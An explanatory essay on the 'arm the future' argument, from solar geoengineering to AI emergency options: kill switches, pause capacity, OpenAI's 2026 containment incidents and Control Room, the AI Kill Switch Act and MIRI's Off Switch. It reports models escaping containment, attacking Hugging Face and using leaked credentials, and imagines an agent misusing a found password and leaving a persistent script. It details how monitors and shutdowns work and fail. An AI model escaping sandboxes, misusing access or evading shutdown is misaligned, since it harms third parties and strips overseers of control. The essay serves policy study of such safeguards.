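# Preparing emergency options for AI crises: the arm-the-future argument and its moral hazards

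## What is the argument for arming the future?

The arm-the-future argument defends work on remedies that nobody wants to use. Its proponents reason that even if an option is bad in itself, it may one day be the lesser of two evils. It will help then only if it is ready, so people should start preparing it now. The name comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), a paper about solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight away from the Earth to offset global warming. A similar argument now appears in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where it supports emergency options, which are tools, legal powers or agreements prepared in advance for use only in a crisis. The climate version comes first here because it is twenty years old and its critics have had time to find its weaknesses.

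### Sulphur in the stratosphere

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles, sulphates in most proposals, into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect for a year or two. To keep the planet about 1 °C cooler, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, operators would have to inject roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as Mount Pinatubo released in 1991, in the eruption with the largest climate effect in 140 years. The particles fall out within a year or so, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the spraying might have to continue for many decades or longer. It would not remove the carbon dioxide, so the oceans would go on acidifying. Rainfall could also change for the worse in some regions, and current models cannot reliably predict which. If the operators stopped, most of the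 suppressed warming would return within one or two decades. Climate scientists call this the termination effect, and after a long period of spraying it would be very hard on ecosystems that cannot adapt quickly.

Officials had toyed with such ideas for decades. In 1965, a US presidential advisory committee suggested scattering reflective particles over the oceans, according to the political scientist Ina Möller in SRM360's *Different Takes*, a 2026 set of reflections. Most climate scientists disapproved of even discussing such proposals. Then Paul Crutzen's *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006) called for active research. Crutzen was difficult to ignore because he had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone.

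Crutzen's essay starts from a dilemma about air pollution. Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur, which forms particles that cool it. Particle pollution also causes more than 500,000 premature deaths a year, according to a World Health Organization figure that Crutzen cites. Governments have to clean it up, but doing so will expose some of the warming that the particles have masked. In one model, a complete clean-up warms most continents by 0.8 °C and the Arctic by 4 °C. Cutting greenhouse gases would resolve the dilemma, and Crutzen calls that by far the preferred course, but he describes attempts to do it as "grossly unsuccessful". Stabilising carbon dioxide required cutting emissions by 60 to 80 percent, yet they had grown by 2 percent from 2001 to 2002.

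Given this record of failure, Crutzen argued that scientists should study sulphur injection, first in computer models and then, if the results looked good, in small atmospheric tests. He thought that if large emission cuts did not come and temperatures rose fast, only something like sulphur injection could lower temperatures quickly. Pinatubo had cooled the surface by about 0.5 °C in the year after it erupted, and a deliberate programme would begin to work within about half a year. He suggested warming of more than 2 °C, or of more than 0.2 °C per decade, as a possible trigger, meaning the evidence or event that permits or requires the use of an emergency option. He added that nobody should use the possibility of sulphur injection to justify inadequate climate policy. The best outcome would be emission cuts deep enough to make the scheme unnecessary, but this looked to him like "a pious wish".

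Readers disagree about why Crutzen wrote the essay. Hamilton (2011), in *Ethical Anxieties About Geoengineering*, thinks his primary reason was the clean-up of air pollution. Gardiner thinks political inertia was the deeper reason, since Crutzen himself says that cutting greenhouse gases would solve the pollution problem too. The text supports Gardiner's reading, because Crutzen would have had no reason to write the essay if governments had been cutting emissions on schedule.

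### The nine steps

Gardiner sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which he labels AFA1 to AFA9. They differ a good deal in kind.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| AFA1 | Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change. | Judgement about policy, conceded at the outset |
| AFA2 | Some fifteen years of trying have achieved little. | Factual record |
| AFA3 | The near future will probably be no different. | Factual forecast |
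| AFA4 | Without very large cuts soon, people may one day (probably fifty or more years on) have to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering. | Factual forecast |
| AFA5 | Both would be bad. | Moral judgement |
| AFA6 | Geoengineering would be less bad. | Moral ranking |
| AFA7 | So people who had to choose should choose geoengineering. | Conditional conclusion |
| AFA8 | Unless serious research begins soon, they will not have that choice. | Forecast about lead time; the move from "later" to "now" |
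| AFA9 | So research must begin now. | Practical conclusion |

The argument's early factual steps have held up. According to SRM360, carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2025, more than 25 percent above their level when Crutzen wrote. The Royal Society cites an estimate that, under current policies, warming will almost certainly pass 2 °C by 2100 and has a better than one-in-three chance of passing 3 °C. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, an October 2026 memo from the French international-relations institute, cites a United Nations forecast that warming will peak between 2.2 and 3.6 °C this century. These figures make a hot century likely, but they do not establish the situation in AFA4, where catastrophe and geoengineering are the only options left.

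There is also evidence for AFA8. In 2006, Crutzen guessed that adding sulphur to the air would need twenty years of intensive international research before anyone could use it, according to BioEd Online's news story *Should we flood air with sulphur*. The Royal Society cites an estimate of a decade or more for the equipment and infrastructure alone. A government that waited for the emergency before starting would be too late.

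But those lead times have to be considered alongside AFA4. If the emergency is fifty years off and preparation takes twenty, preparation can wait thirty years. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Gardiner cites in a note, warned that technology might change so much over half a century that early preparation would be worthless. The claim in AFA9 that preparation should start "now" therefore rests mostly on not knowing when the emergency will come. It also needs a premise missing from the list, that keeping the option open is worth whatever must be given up to do so, because long lead times alone don't create a duty to prepare.

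### Two weaker arguments

Gardiner rejects two simpler arguments for geoengineering before reaching the nine steps. One is that geoengineering is the cheapest answer to climate change. Crutzen had estimated that replacing the cooling lost through cleaner air would cost $25 billion to $50 billion a year, or about $25 to $50 for each person in the rich world. Global military spending at the time was close to $1,000 billion a year. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would take nearly three times as much sulphur in the stratosphere. Enthusiasts add that the scheme needs no treaty, because one country or even one company could carry it out.

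Gardiner replies that the price covers only the delivery of the sulphur. It leaves out the side effects, which are most people's reason for opposing the idea, just as the price of the knife leaves out the risks of brain surgery. Ocean acidification would continue and might require further technical fixes, and the major powers would not stand aside while one of them adjusted the climate. Later work supports this last point. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature, and the Royal Society warns that uncoordinated spraying by a single party in one hemisphere could disturb the climate in distant regions. Gardiner also asks whether a quick technical fix is the right way to treat a natural world that people are already damaging in so many other ways. Together,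 these objections create a presumption against geoengineering that any argument for it has to overcome.

The other simple argument is that research does no harm. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wanted scientists to study geoengineering freely, to weed out bad proposals and encourage good ones, while agreeing among themselves to a moratorium on testing and deployment. Gardiner answers that funding one project takes money from others, and that some knowledge is trivial, such as the number of blades of grass in the back gardens of Washington State. Some research is worse than trivial, such as a search for the cheapest method of genocide. Big projects also gather momentum, because people like to justify what they have already spent and institutions form to promote the projects. And an informal agreement among scientists will not stop a rogue government from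 using published results.

Advocates of research have since tightened their case. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) complains that after six decades of papers nobody can tell whether the world could ever use stratospheric aerosol injection responsibly or should rule it out. The plan works backward from that decision and lists 45 research activities. This is a better defence of research than an appeal to knowledge for its own sake. It is also a more modest aim than arming anyone, since the research might lead the world to rule the tool out.

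The arm-the-future argument improves on the two simpler arguments by conceding that geoengineering is bad and that emission cuts are better. It then offers preventing a catastrophe as a reason strong enough to outweigh the badness. That reason also explains why this research should come ahead of other research, which Cicerone's appeal to free inquiry could not. It even makes the work look like an obligation to future generations, the best that a world unwilling to cut emissions can still do for them. The argument persuades people who dislike technological fixes. Gardiner quotes the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who generally opposed geoengineering, as saying that a version of the argument "effectively countered" the doubts of a National Academy panel in 1992. Supporters of the emergency rationale wanted a finished technology to put "on the shelf". By 2011 Hamilton judged this rationale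 to be dominant, ahead of two rivals: that geoengineering allows time for clean energy to become cheaper, and that it is simply the best option.

### If the choice is forced

Gardiner questions even AFA7, the step from judging an option less bad to choosing it. Following Bernard Williams, he suggests that some acts are unthinkable, meaning that a decent person would not treat them as options. Other acts may be justified and still mar the life of whoever commits them. His example is *Sophie's Choice*, William Styron's novel about a mother who must give up one child to the Nazis or lose both. Geoengineering might similarly mar the lives of those who undertake it, since it could harm people whom the unaltered climate would have spared.

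In *Picking Our Poison*, published in *Social Philosophy and Policy*, Freiman (2022) argues that if people really must choose between catastrophic environmental harm and the less harmful option of geoengineering, they ought to geoengineer. People who call an option unthinkable, Freiman argues, still need to find out what would happen without it. Geoengineering might do unforeseen long-term damage, but so might the climate change it would hold back, so Freiman concludes that uncertainty alone cannot rule it out. On what is owed to the people geoengineering would hurt, Freiman cites the philosopher Eric Mack's principle that someone who would otherwise freeze to death may break into an empty cabin but then owes the owner compensation.

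Freiman's argument is stronger here. A theory that condemns both options in a forced choice doesn't help the person who has to choose, and Gardiner concedes that Sophie's decision may have been the best one available to her. Even if she chose rightly, she can still have good reason to grieve over it for the rest of her life.

### From choosing later to preparing now

Suppose, then, that AFA7 is true. Whether to prepare is still an open question, and some simple algebra shows why. Let *p* be the chance of the emergency if nobody prepares and *q* the chance if somebody does. Let *L* be the loss in an emergency without the backup, *B* the loss with it, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation reduces the expected loss only if

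*qB* + *C* < *pL*.

Freiman's conditional concerns cases in which *B* is smaller than *L* and gives no information about the other three quantities. Gardiner makes the corresponding objection in words, that the argument proceeds as if research had no influence on whether the nightmare happens. In the formula, this means setting *q* equal to *p*.

How much this matters depends on how good the backup is. Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100 units without the backup. If the backup would cut the loss to 40, preparing for the emergency would do more harm than good only if it raised the probability above 50 percent, leaving aside the cost *C*. If the backup would cut the loss only to 80, the threshold is 25 percent. The stronger the backup, the worse the people who rely on it can behave before preparing it does net harm.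 The calculation also treats all losses as falling on one party, whereas in the climate case one generation benefits from the fossil fuel and another has to live with the sulphur.

Another problem, whatever the value of *q*, is that the formula compares preparing this backup with doing nothing, when the money and talent could go elsewhere. A bystander who sees a toddler drowning in a pond should not stop to ask how the child got there, but someone planning for such accidents should, and might build a low wall around the pond. Gardiner's climate equivalents include a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, a strategic reserve of solar panels for rapid deployment, and an international programme for refugees. Some of these would prevent the emergency and others would soften it, and none is stigmatised as a lesser evil.

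He also offers a parody in which climate chaos may one day force a family to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Fighting is less bad, and a family that has not trained will be unable to fight, so the parents should take their children out of school now and teach them wilderness combat. This argument has the same steps as the original, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion, because it is too early and the parents have better ways to respond to climate change. Gardiner concludes only that the case for geoengineering research is far from straightforward. The parody does not refute that case, since research requires a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a child's schooling. Freiman notes that people who push for better climate policy but expect to lose the vote cannot be blamed for working on a backup.

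### Moral hazard and its neighbours

Several mechanisms could make *q* larger than *p*, and writers on climate tend to call them all "moral hazard". In the strict sense, moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone or something else will bear or limit the loss. A bank that expects a government bailout makes riskier loans because it keeps the profits in good years and taxpayers cover the losses in bad ones. Risk compensation is using a system more dangerously because it has become safer, as when a driver speeds up because a seat belt makes them feel secure. Unlike the bank, the driver can't pass the losses to someone else. Crowding out happens when one measure replaces another, as when a finance ministry sets up a bailout fund and then lays off its bank inspectors. Similarly, a transport ministry might cite seat belts as a reason to put off straightening a deadly bend, even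 if every driver is as careful as before.

Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, argue that "moral hazard" is a misnomer for the climate worry, which they would call crowding out. They regard the effect as real and expect vested interests to exploit it, but do not accept it as a reason to avoid research. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, trace the term to nineteenth-century insurers. Some insurers used it to mean arson for the payout and others to mean mere carelessness, and in 1885 an insurance commentator was already complaining of "a jumble of ideas". Economists later settled on undetected changes in behaviour that insurance causes or worsens, as when the owner of an insured building decides against an expensive fire-protection system.

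The distinctions matter because each problem needs a different remedy. Making the bank's owners pay first would discourage reckless lending, but it would do nothing about a ministry that has lost interest in inspection. Jebari and colleagues add that an insurer can do little except price the customer's carelessness into the premium, whereas a government can introduce a backup alongside other measures that keep prevention going. This means *q* depends partly on government policy. They also suspect, though they offer this only as a plausible guess, that talk of moral hazard encourages the substitution it warns against by presenting backup and prevention as alternatives. Most people in the climate debate still use "moral hazard" loosely, for any way in which a backup plan weakens the main plan.

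### Three objections and three kinds of AI option

Three objections from the climate debate could also apply to AI. The moral hazard objection is that people with a backup will take more risk or put less effort into prevention. Lin's *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?* finds this likely for the climate, while Reynolds's *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation concern* finds it unproven. The moral corruption objection is that preparing a backup lets those responsible for a danger excuse their failure to prevent it. "Moral corruption" is Gardiner's term for bending moral argument to suit one's own interests, often without noticing. The presumed-emergency objection is that preparing for an emergency takes it for granted, or makes it more likely.

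Crutzen and Gardiner were writing about sulphur, and applying their conclusions to AI requires further argument. The AI proposals fall into three kinds. Shutdown infrastructure is the technical and legal means to stop AI systems that are already running. Pause capacity is the ability of companies or states to stop developing more capable AI and to check that others have stopped. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a specified action if events cross a stated threshold, or if others take the same action.

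## How would an emergency shutdown of AI systems work?

Shutdown infrastructure is the easiest of the three kinds of AI emergency option to picture, because its popular name, the kill switch, suggests a single off switch. Refineries and chemical plants come close to having one, with automatic systems that halt a process when sensors detect a hazardous condition. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji's *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the term in the same sense, for anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event.

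An AI model is harder to shut down than a refinery, which stands in one place and has one operator. The model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and the developer runs copies of that file on many chips, often in data centres that another company owns. Customers reach those copies over the internet. Many of them use the model as an agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, and one agent may hold logins for several more companies' services. Nobody can stop all of this with one action, and shutting down the data centres or internet cables would also stop a great deal of unrelated work.

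### Who holds which switch

Feldgoise and colleagues divide the problem into levels, from the physical hardware up to the software and communications that let a model act. Each level has an owner who has the technical control to carry out a shutdown and who may not be the company that built the model. Actions at each level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre can unplug one chip or shut down entirely.

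| Level | Narrow and broad actions | Who usually holds the switch | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Disconnect one chip, or every chip running the model | Data-centre operator or cloud company | Other jobs on the same chips |
| Data centre | Shut down one hall, or cut power to the site | Site operator; from outside, the electricity supplier | Every customer's work at the site, whether or not it involves AI |
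| Network | Block one address, or disconnect many | Cloud company or internet provider | Everyone who shares those addresses; programs already running inside carry on |
| Model access | Suspend one account, or withdraw the model from all users | Developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Every product and service built on the model |
| Agent's credentials | Cancel one password or key, or all of a customer's keys | The service that issued them | People and programs that use the same keys |

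The narrow actions do less damage, but whoever takes them has to know exactly which account, chip or key is involved. The less an operator knows, the more they have to shut down, so the right action depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest, the developer or its partners can filter the criminal's address, restrict access to the model, block the software that connects the model to its tools, or disconnect chips. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment and the company running it has not noticed, stopping it may take several of the broader actions at once, and the organizations that control them will have to coordinate.

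Credentials are easy to overlook because the developer often doesn't control them. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack involved compromised accounts across four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Other OpenAI agents used developer keys they had found online to obtain data from the US Census Bureau. OpenAI could stop its agents, but only the services that had issued the keys could cancel those keys. Until then, anyone else who found the keys could use them.

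If someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer cannot shut that copy down. Suspending accounts has no effect on it, and whoever owns the machines it runs on controls whether it is switched off. This is the normal situation for models whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

### One incident, from alarm to confirmed stop

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials may have to find out several things before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident is coming from, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls the means of doing so and how to reach them, and how to check that the stop has worked. This can take a long time even when everybody cooperates, as an imagined incident shows.

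A wholesaler uses an AI agent to match invoices with payments overnight. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email and uses it to "correct" the supplier's records. At 02:00 the supplier's accounting software flags hundreds of strange edits, and at 02:10 the supplier cancels the password. This stops the edits but also breaks the supplier's overnight billing, because the billing program used the same password.

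The supplier still doesn't know who or what was responsible. It has only an internet address belonging to a cloud company. The cloud company could disconnect that address immediately, but two hundred other customers share it, so an engineer first works out which customer was connected to the supplier, then reaches the wholesaler's night manager by phone at 02:50. The manager recognises the agent's work and calls the developer, which suspends the wholesaler's account at 03:05. This cuts the agent off from the model it runs on, so it can no longer do anything.

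The agent had also written a small script that emails revised bills to another batch of the wholesaler's customers every hour. The script is ordinary software and doesn't need a model, so it is still running on a rented server. The 04:00 batch goes out before anyone finds the script. The cloud company deletes the server at 04:20, and everyone waits to see whether more bills go out at 05:00. None do, and at 05:10 the four companies agree that the incident is over. The supplier then starts restoring its records from a backup, because a kill switch can't restore them.

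Each switch in this story took seconds to use. People spent the other three hours finding out which one to use and whose it was. An official with the legal power to order a stop would have needed the same information. Shutdown infrastructure includes basic records, and the wholesaler could have saved an hour by keeping the developer's emergency number and a list of everything its agent was allowed to access.

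### What OpenAI built after its 2026 incidents

Stopping a model should be much simpler inside a single company that owns the model, employs the researchers and controls the computing systems, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that it still takes practice.

The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, when a research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. On 4 July, an internal service that the model had been misusing became unstable and stopped working, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot".

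According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

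Fortune described the August pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI had a second reason to pause. On 7 August, it had concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold until it had worked out further safeguards. The pause was therefore partly the result of a commitment OpenAI had made in advance.

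OpenAI also described a new alert process in August. Automated detectors monitor a model as it works and pass anything concerning to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

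This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run. Researchers under pressure to finish might otherwise keep it going while they argued about an ambiguous alert. Under the rule, the run stops if they haven't settled the argument within half an hour. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

A real test came on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information got through a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, TechSpot reported, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection was faster than promised, but stopping the run was unexpectedly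 difficult. If this was a highest-priority alert, as an escape to the internet presumably would be, the teams overran their half hour by about two hours.

日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers of the network. According to TechSpot, OpenAI planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. The pause was an expensive response to some questions sent to a chatbot, but OpenAI could not know whether the next escape would be as harmless.

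### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connected to every research job in which a model produces output, whether the purpose is training, evaluation or data processing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how a stop works:

1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
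2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software refuses the request, and the job gets nothing more from the model.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software may keep using a temporary record of recent permissions until it expires. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The design addresses two weaknesses of simpler switches. The refusal happens in the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. Control Room also "fails closed", meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. The drawback is that one fault can halt OpenAI's most advanced research. A laboratory can tolerate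 that, but a hospital that relied on a public AI service probably could not. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing the models it offers to the public.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop. If the August targets still apply, the alert may take 30 minutes and the human review another 30, so the halt is only about one percent of the whole process and speeding it up would make little difference. In that hour, 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI has used at once on a single mathematical problem, could do as much work as one agent running day and night for more than a year.

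Letting the monitoring system stop jobs by itself would make much more difference. In Control Room, the monitor can raise an alert or suspend a job directly, depending on the risk. Automatic stops will interrupt some harmless work, and the stop that failed on 20 September was automatic, so people still need to be ready to intervene by hand.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, places the shutdown within a three-stage scheme: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Training runs have no internet connection, and groups of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps first. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically pages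 the security team and stops the job. Once staff use a model for everyday work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so isolation no longer offers much protection. After public release, the variety of users and tasks grows much further. A clean shutdown therefore becomes harder at each stage, as more people depend on the model and more of what it has done lies outside OpenAI's control.

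### What governments have proposed

OpenAI designed these arrangements itself, and another developer might have nothing comparable. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require some form of shutdown capability. The 13 July draft of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), published by Lieu's office, would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The systems must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The bill would exempt systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

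A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

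The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such actions after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Any of the following would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
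- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second of these requires anyone to have been hurt, so the Secretary could sometimes act before serious damage was done. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exception could matter a great deal in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because the model responsible was taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The draft doesn't settle whether the exception would cover the whole episode, as a company could argue, or whether the test ended when the model left the test environment, as the government could answer.

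After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review, which would provide a legal answer to Feldgoise and colleagues' question about how to check that a system has been stopped. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not reply within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company just over the revenue threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days.

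The bill does less to ensure that the switch will work when needed. It sets no time limit for carrying out a stop and does not require companies to practise one. It also forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That leniency suits paperwork errors better than emergency equipment, because a company whose switch failed in an emergency, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September, might escape a fine by repairing it afterwards.

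A government order would not be quick either. The Secretary would have to learn of the incident, consult two other senior officials and reach a decision, which would probably take longer than the two and a half hours OpenAI took in September. The power would be more useful against a company that knew about a problem and refused to act, or that was unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. Then a few hours' delay would matter less than having someone with the authority to make the company act. The US government had already issued an order against models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, in June 2026, before this bill existed.

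Supporters also expect commercial benefits. In a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and enter "higher-stakes markets". Critics could cite the same prediction as evidence that the bill would lead to risk compensation, with developers taking more risks because they have a safeguard.

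The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, according to the U.S. Congress record. In early August, Rep. Ted Lieu called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year, citing a series of hacks by AI agents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill was still in committee late that month, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues described it and Senate bill 5417 as proposals.

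They put California's effort in the same group. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom issued executive order N-9-26 to speed up independent oversight of AI and to "advance the creation" of a kill switch. Unlike the two bills, the order is in force, but a governor's executive order mainly directs the state's own agencies, and this one calls for progress towards a kill switch rather than a working one. State recommendations followed in November.

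The UK government, by contrast, had rejected calls for an AI kill switch, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026), published by the technology site TechRadar on 14 September. The remark in the headline goes on to place those superintelligences in the US, so the objection is that a British switch would not stop an American system.

The objection is right that British officials could not shut down a model in a Texas data centre, and that a domestic off switch would not protect the country from a powerful system that someone else had lost control of. But Britain could act at most of the levels in the earlier table. The government could give itself the power to cut off British users' access to a foreign model, block network addresses, cancel an agent's credentials for public services, or shut down machines in British data centres. These measures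 would be useful in an incident like the wholesaler's, wherever the developer was based. They would do very little against a superintelligence, so whether they are worth having depends on which of the two emergencies the government is preparing for.

### What exists and what is on paper

Company-level switches exist, and OpenAI has used several of them under pressure. It paused research jobs in July and training in August and September. On 20 September, its alert process worked but its automatic shutdown failed. Control Room now covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the company announced it only after that failure, so the September timeline doesn't show how well it works. The isolation of OpenAI's research systems gets the most regular testing, because the company's own models attack it continuously.

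A coordinated stop across several companies is much less developed. A cloud company can disconnect a server and a bank can cancel a password, as they do in ordinary cyberattacks, but the House bill would not require the organizations that control these different measures to rehearse together or even keep one another's telephone numbers. The federal power to order a shutdown, the audit afterward and the fines for disobeying exist only in draft. Even if Congress enacted all of them, a company that shut down one model as ordered could keep training its successor, and its competitors could keep training their own models.

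## What would it take to be able to pause AI development?

To pause development, a company has to stop the work that makes models more capable: the large training runs, the experiments that lead to better training methods, and the growing share of that research that AI models do themselves. Any company could stop its own work tomorrow by sending its staff home, but it would have a much harder time learning whether its rivals had stopped, especially those in other countries.

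Being able to pause AI development is different from deciding to pause it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that society may need "the option to buy time", that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and that the US government should support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a pause. One signatory wanted the tools ready "before we need them".

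People who disagree about whether to pause AI development can still agree that the capacity to pause it should exist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible. Yet both want the US government to have the power to block a frontier training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.

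### Four futures and an Off Switch

The most detailed plan for pause capacity comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on technical AI safety for two decades before turning to policy. Its researchers fear that companies will soon build artificial superintelligence (AI far better than human experts at every cognitive task) without knowing how to control its goals. They expect this to cause human extinction by default. Many experts put the chance of extinction nearer 10 percent, which MIRI's researchers think would be reason enough to act.

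*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's research agenda (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. It rates each on four dangers: loss of control of AI, misuse by criminals or terrorists, war between great powers, and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
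| Off Switch and Halt | States jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence first and to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold each other back by threatening to attack each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

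These ratings are the judgement of two researchers, Barnett and Scher, who already favour the Halt in the first row. They also rated the Halt as if it works. Three "lows" would be hard to justify if half the world ignored it, and Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as its first drawback.

Barnett and Scher define the Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. The Halt is the decision to use it. The authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have several settings, so that a government worried about terrorists could restrict less than one facing a rogue AI system. It would include the kind of shutdown infrastructure that OpenAI and the US Congress have been working on, but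 Barnett and Scher regard emergency shutdown as insufficient because researchers would still need time to learn how to build safe systems.

A Halt could begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control. Governments would first contain the immediate danger, then impose a pause lasting months or years, and use that time to arrange a moratorium that could last much longer. Companies could still use narrow AI for medicine and biology. The moratorium would end once researchers had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe, though nobody yet has even a theoretical plan for gaining that confidence.

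### Why build it before anyone agrees to use it?

MIRI's researchers would like a Halt, but they ask for the Off Switch because they know governments are not ready to agree to a Halt. They call it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology if it wanted to.

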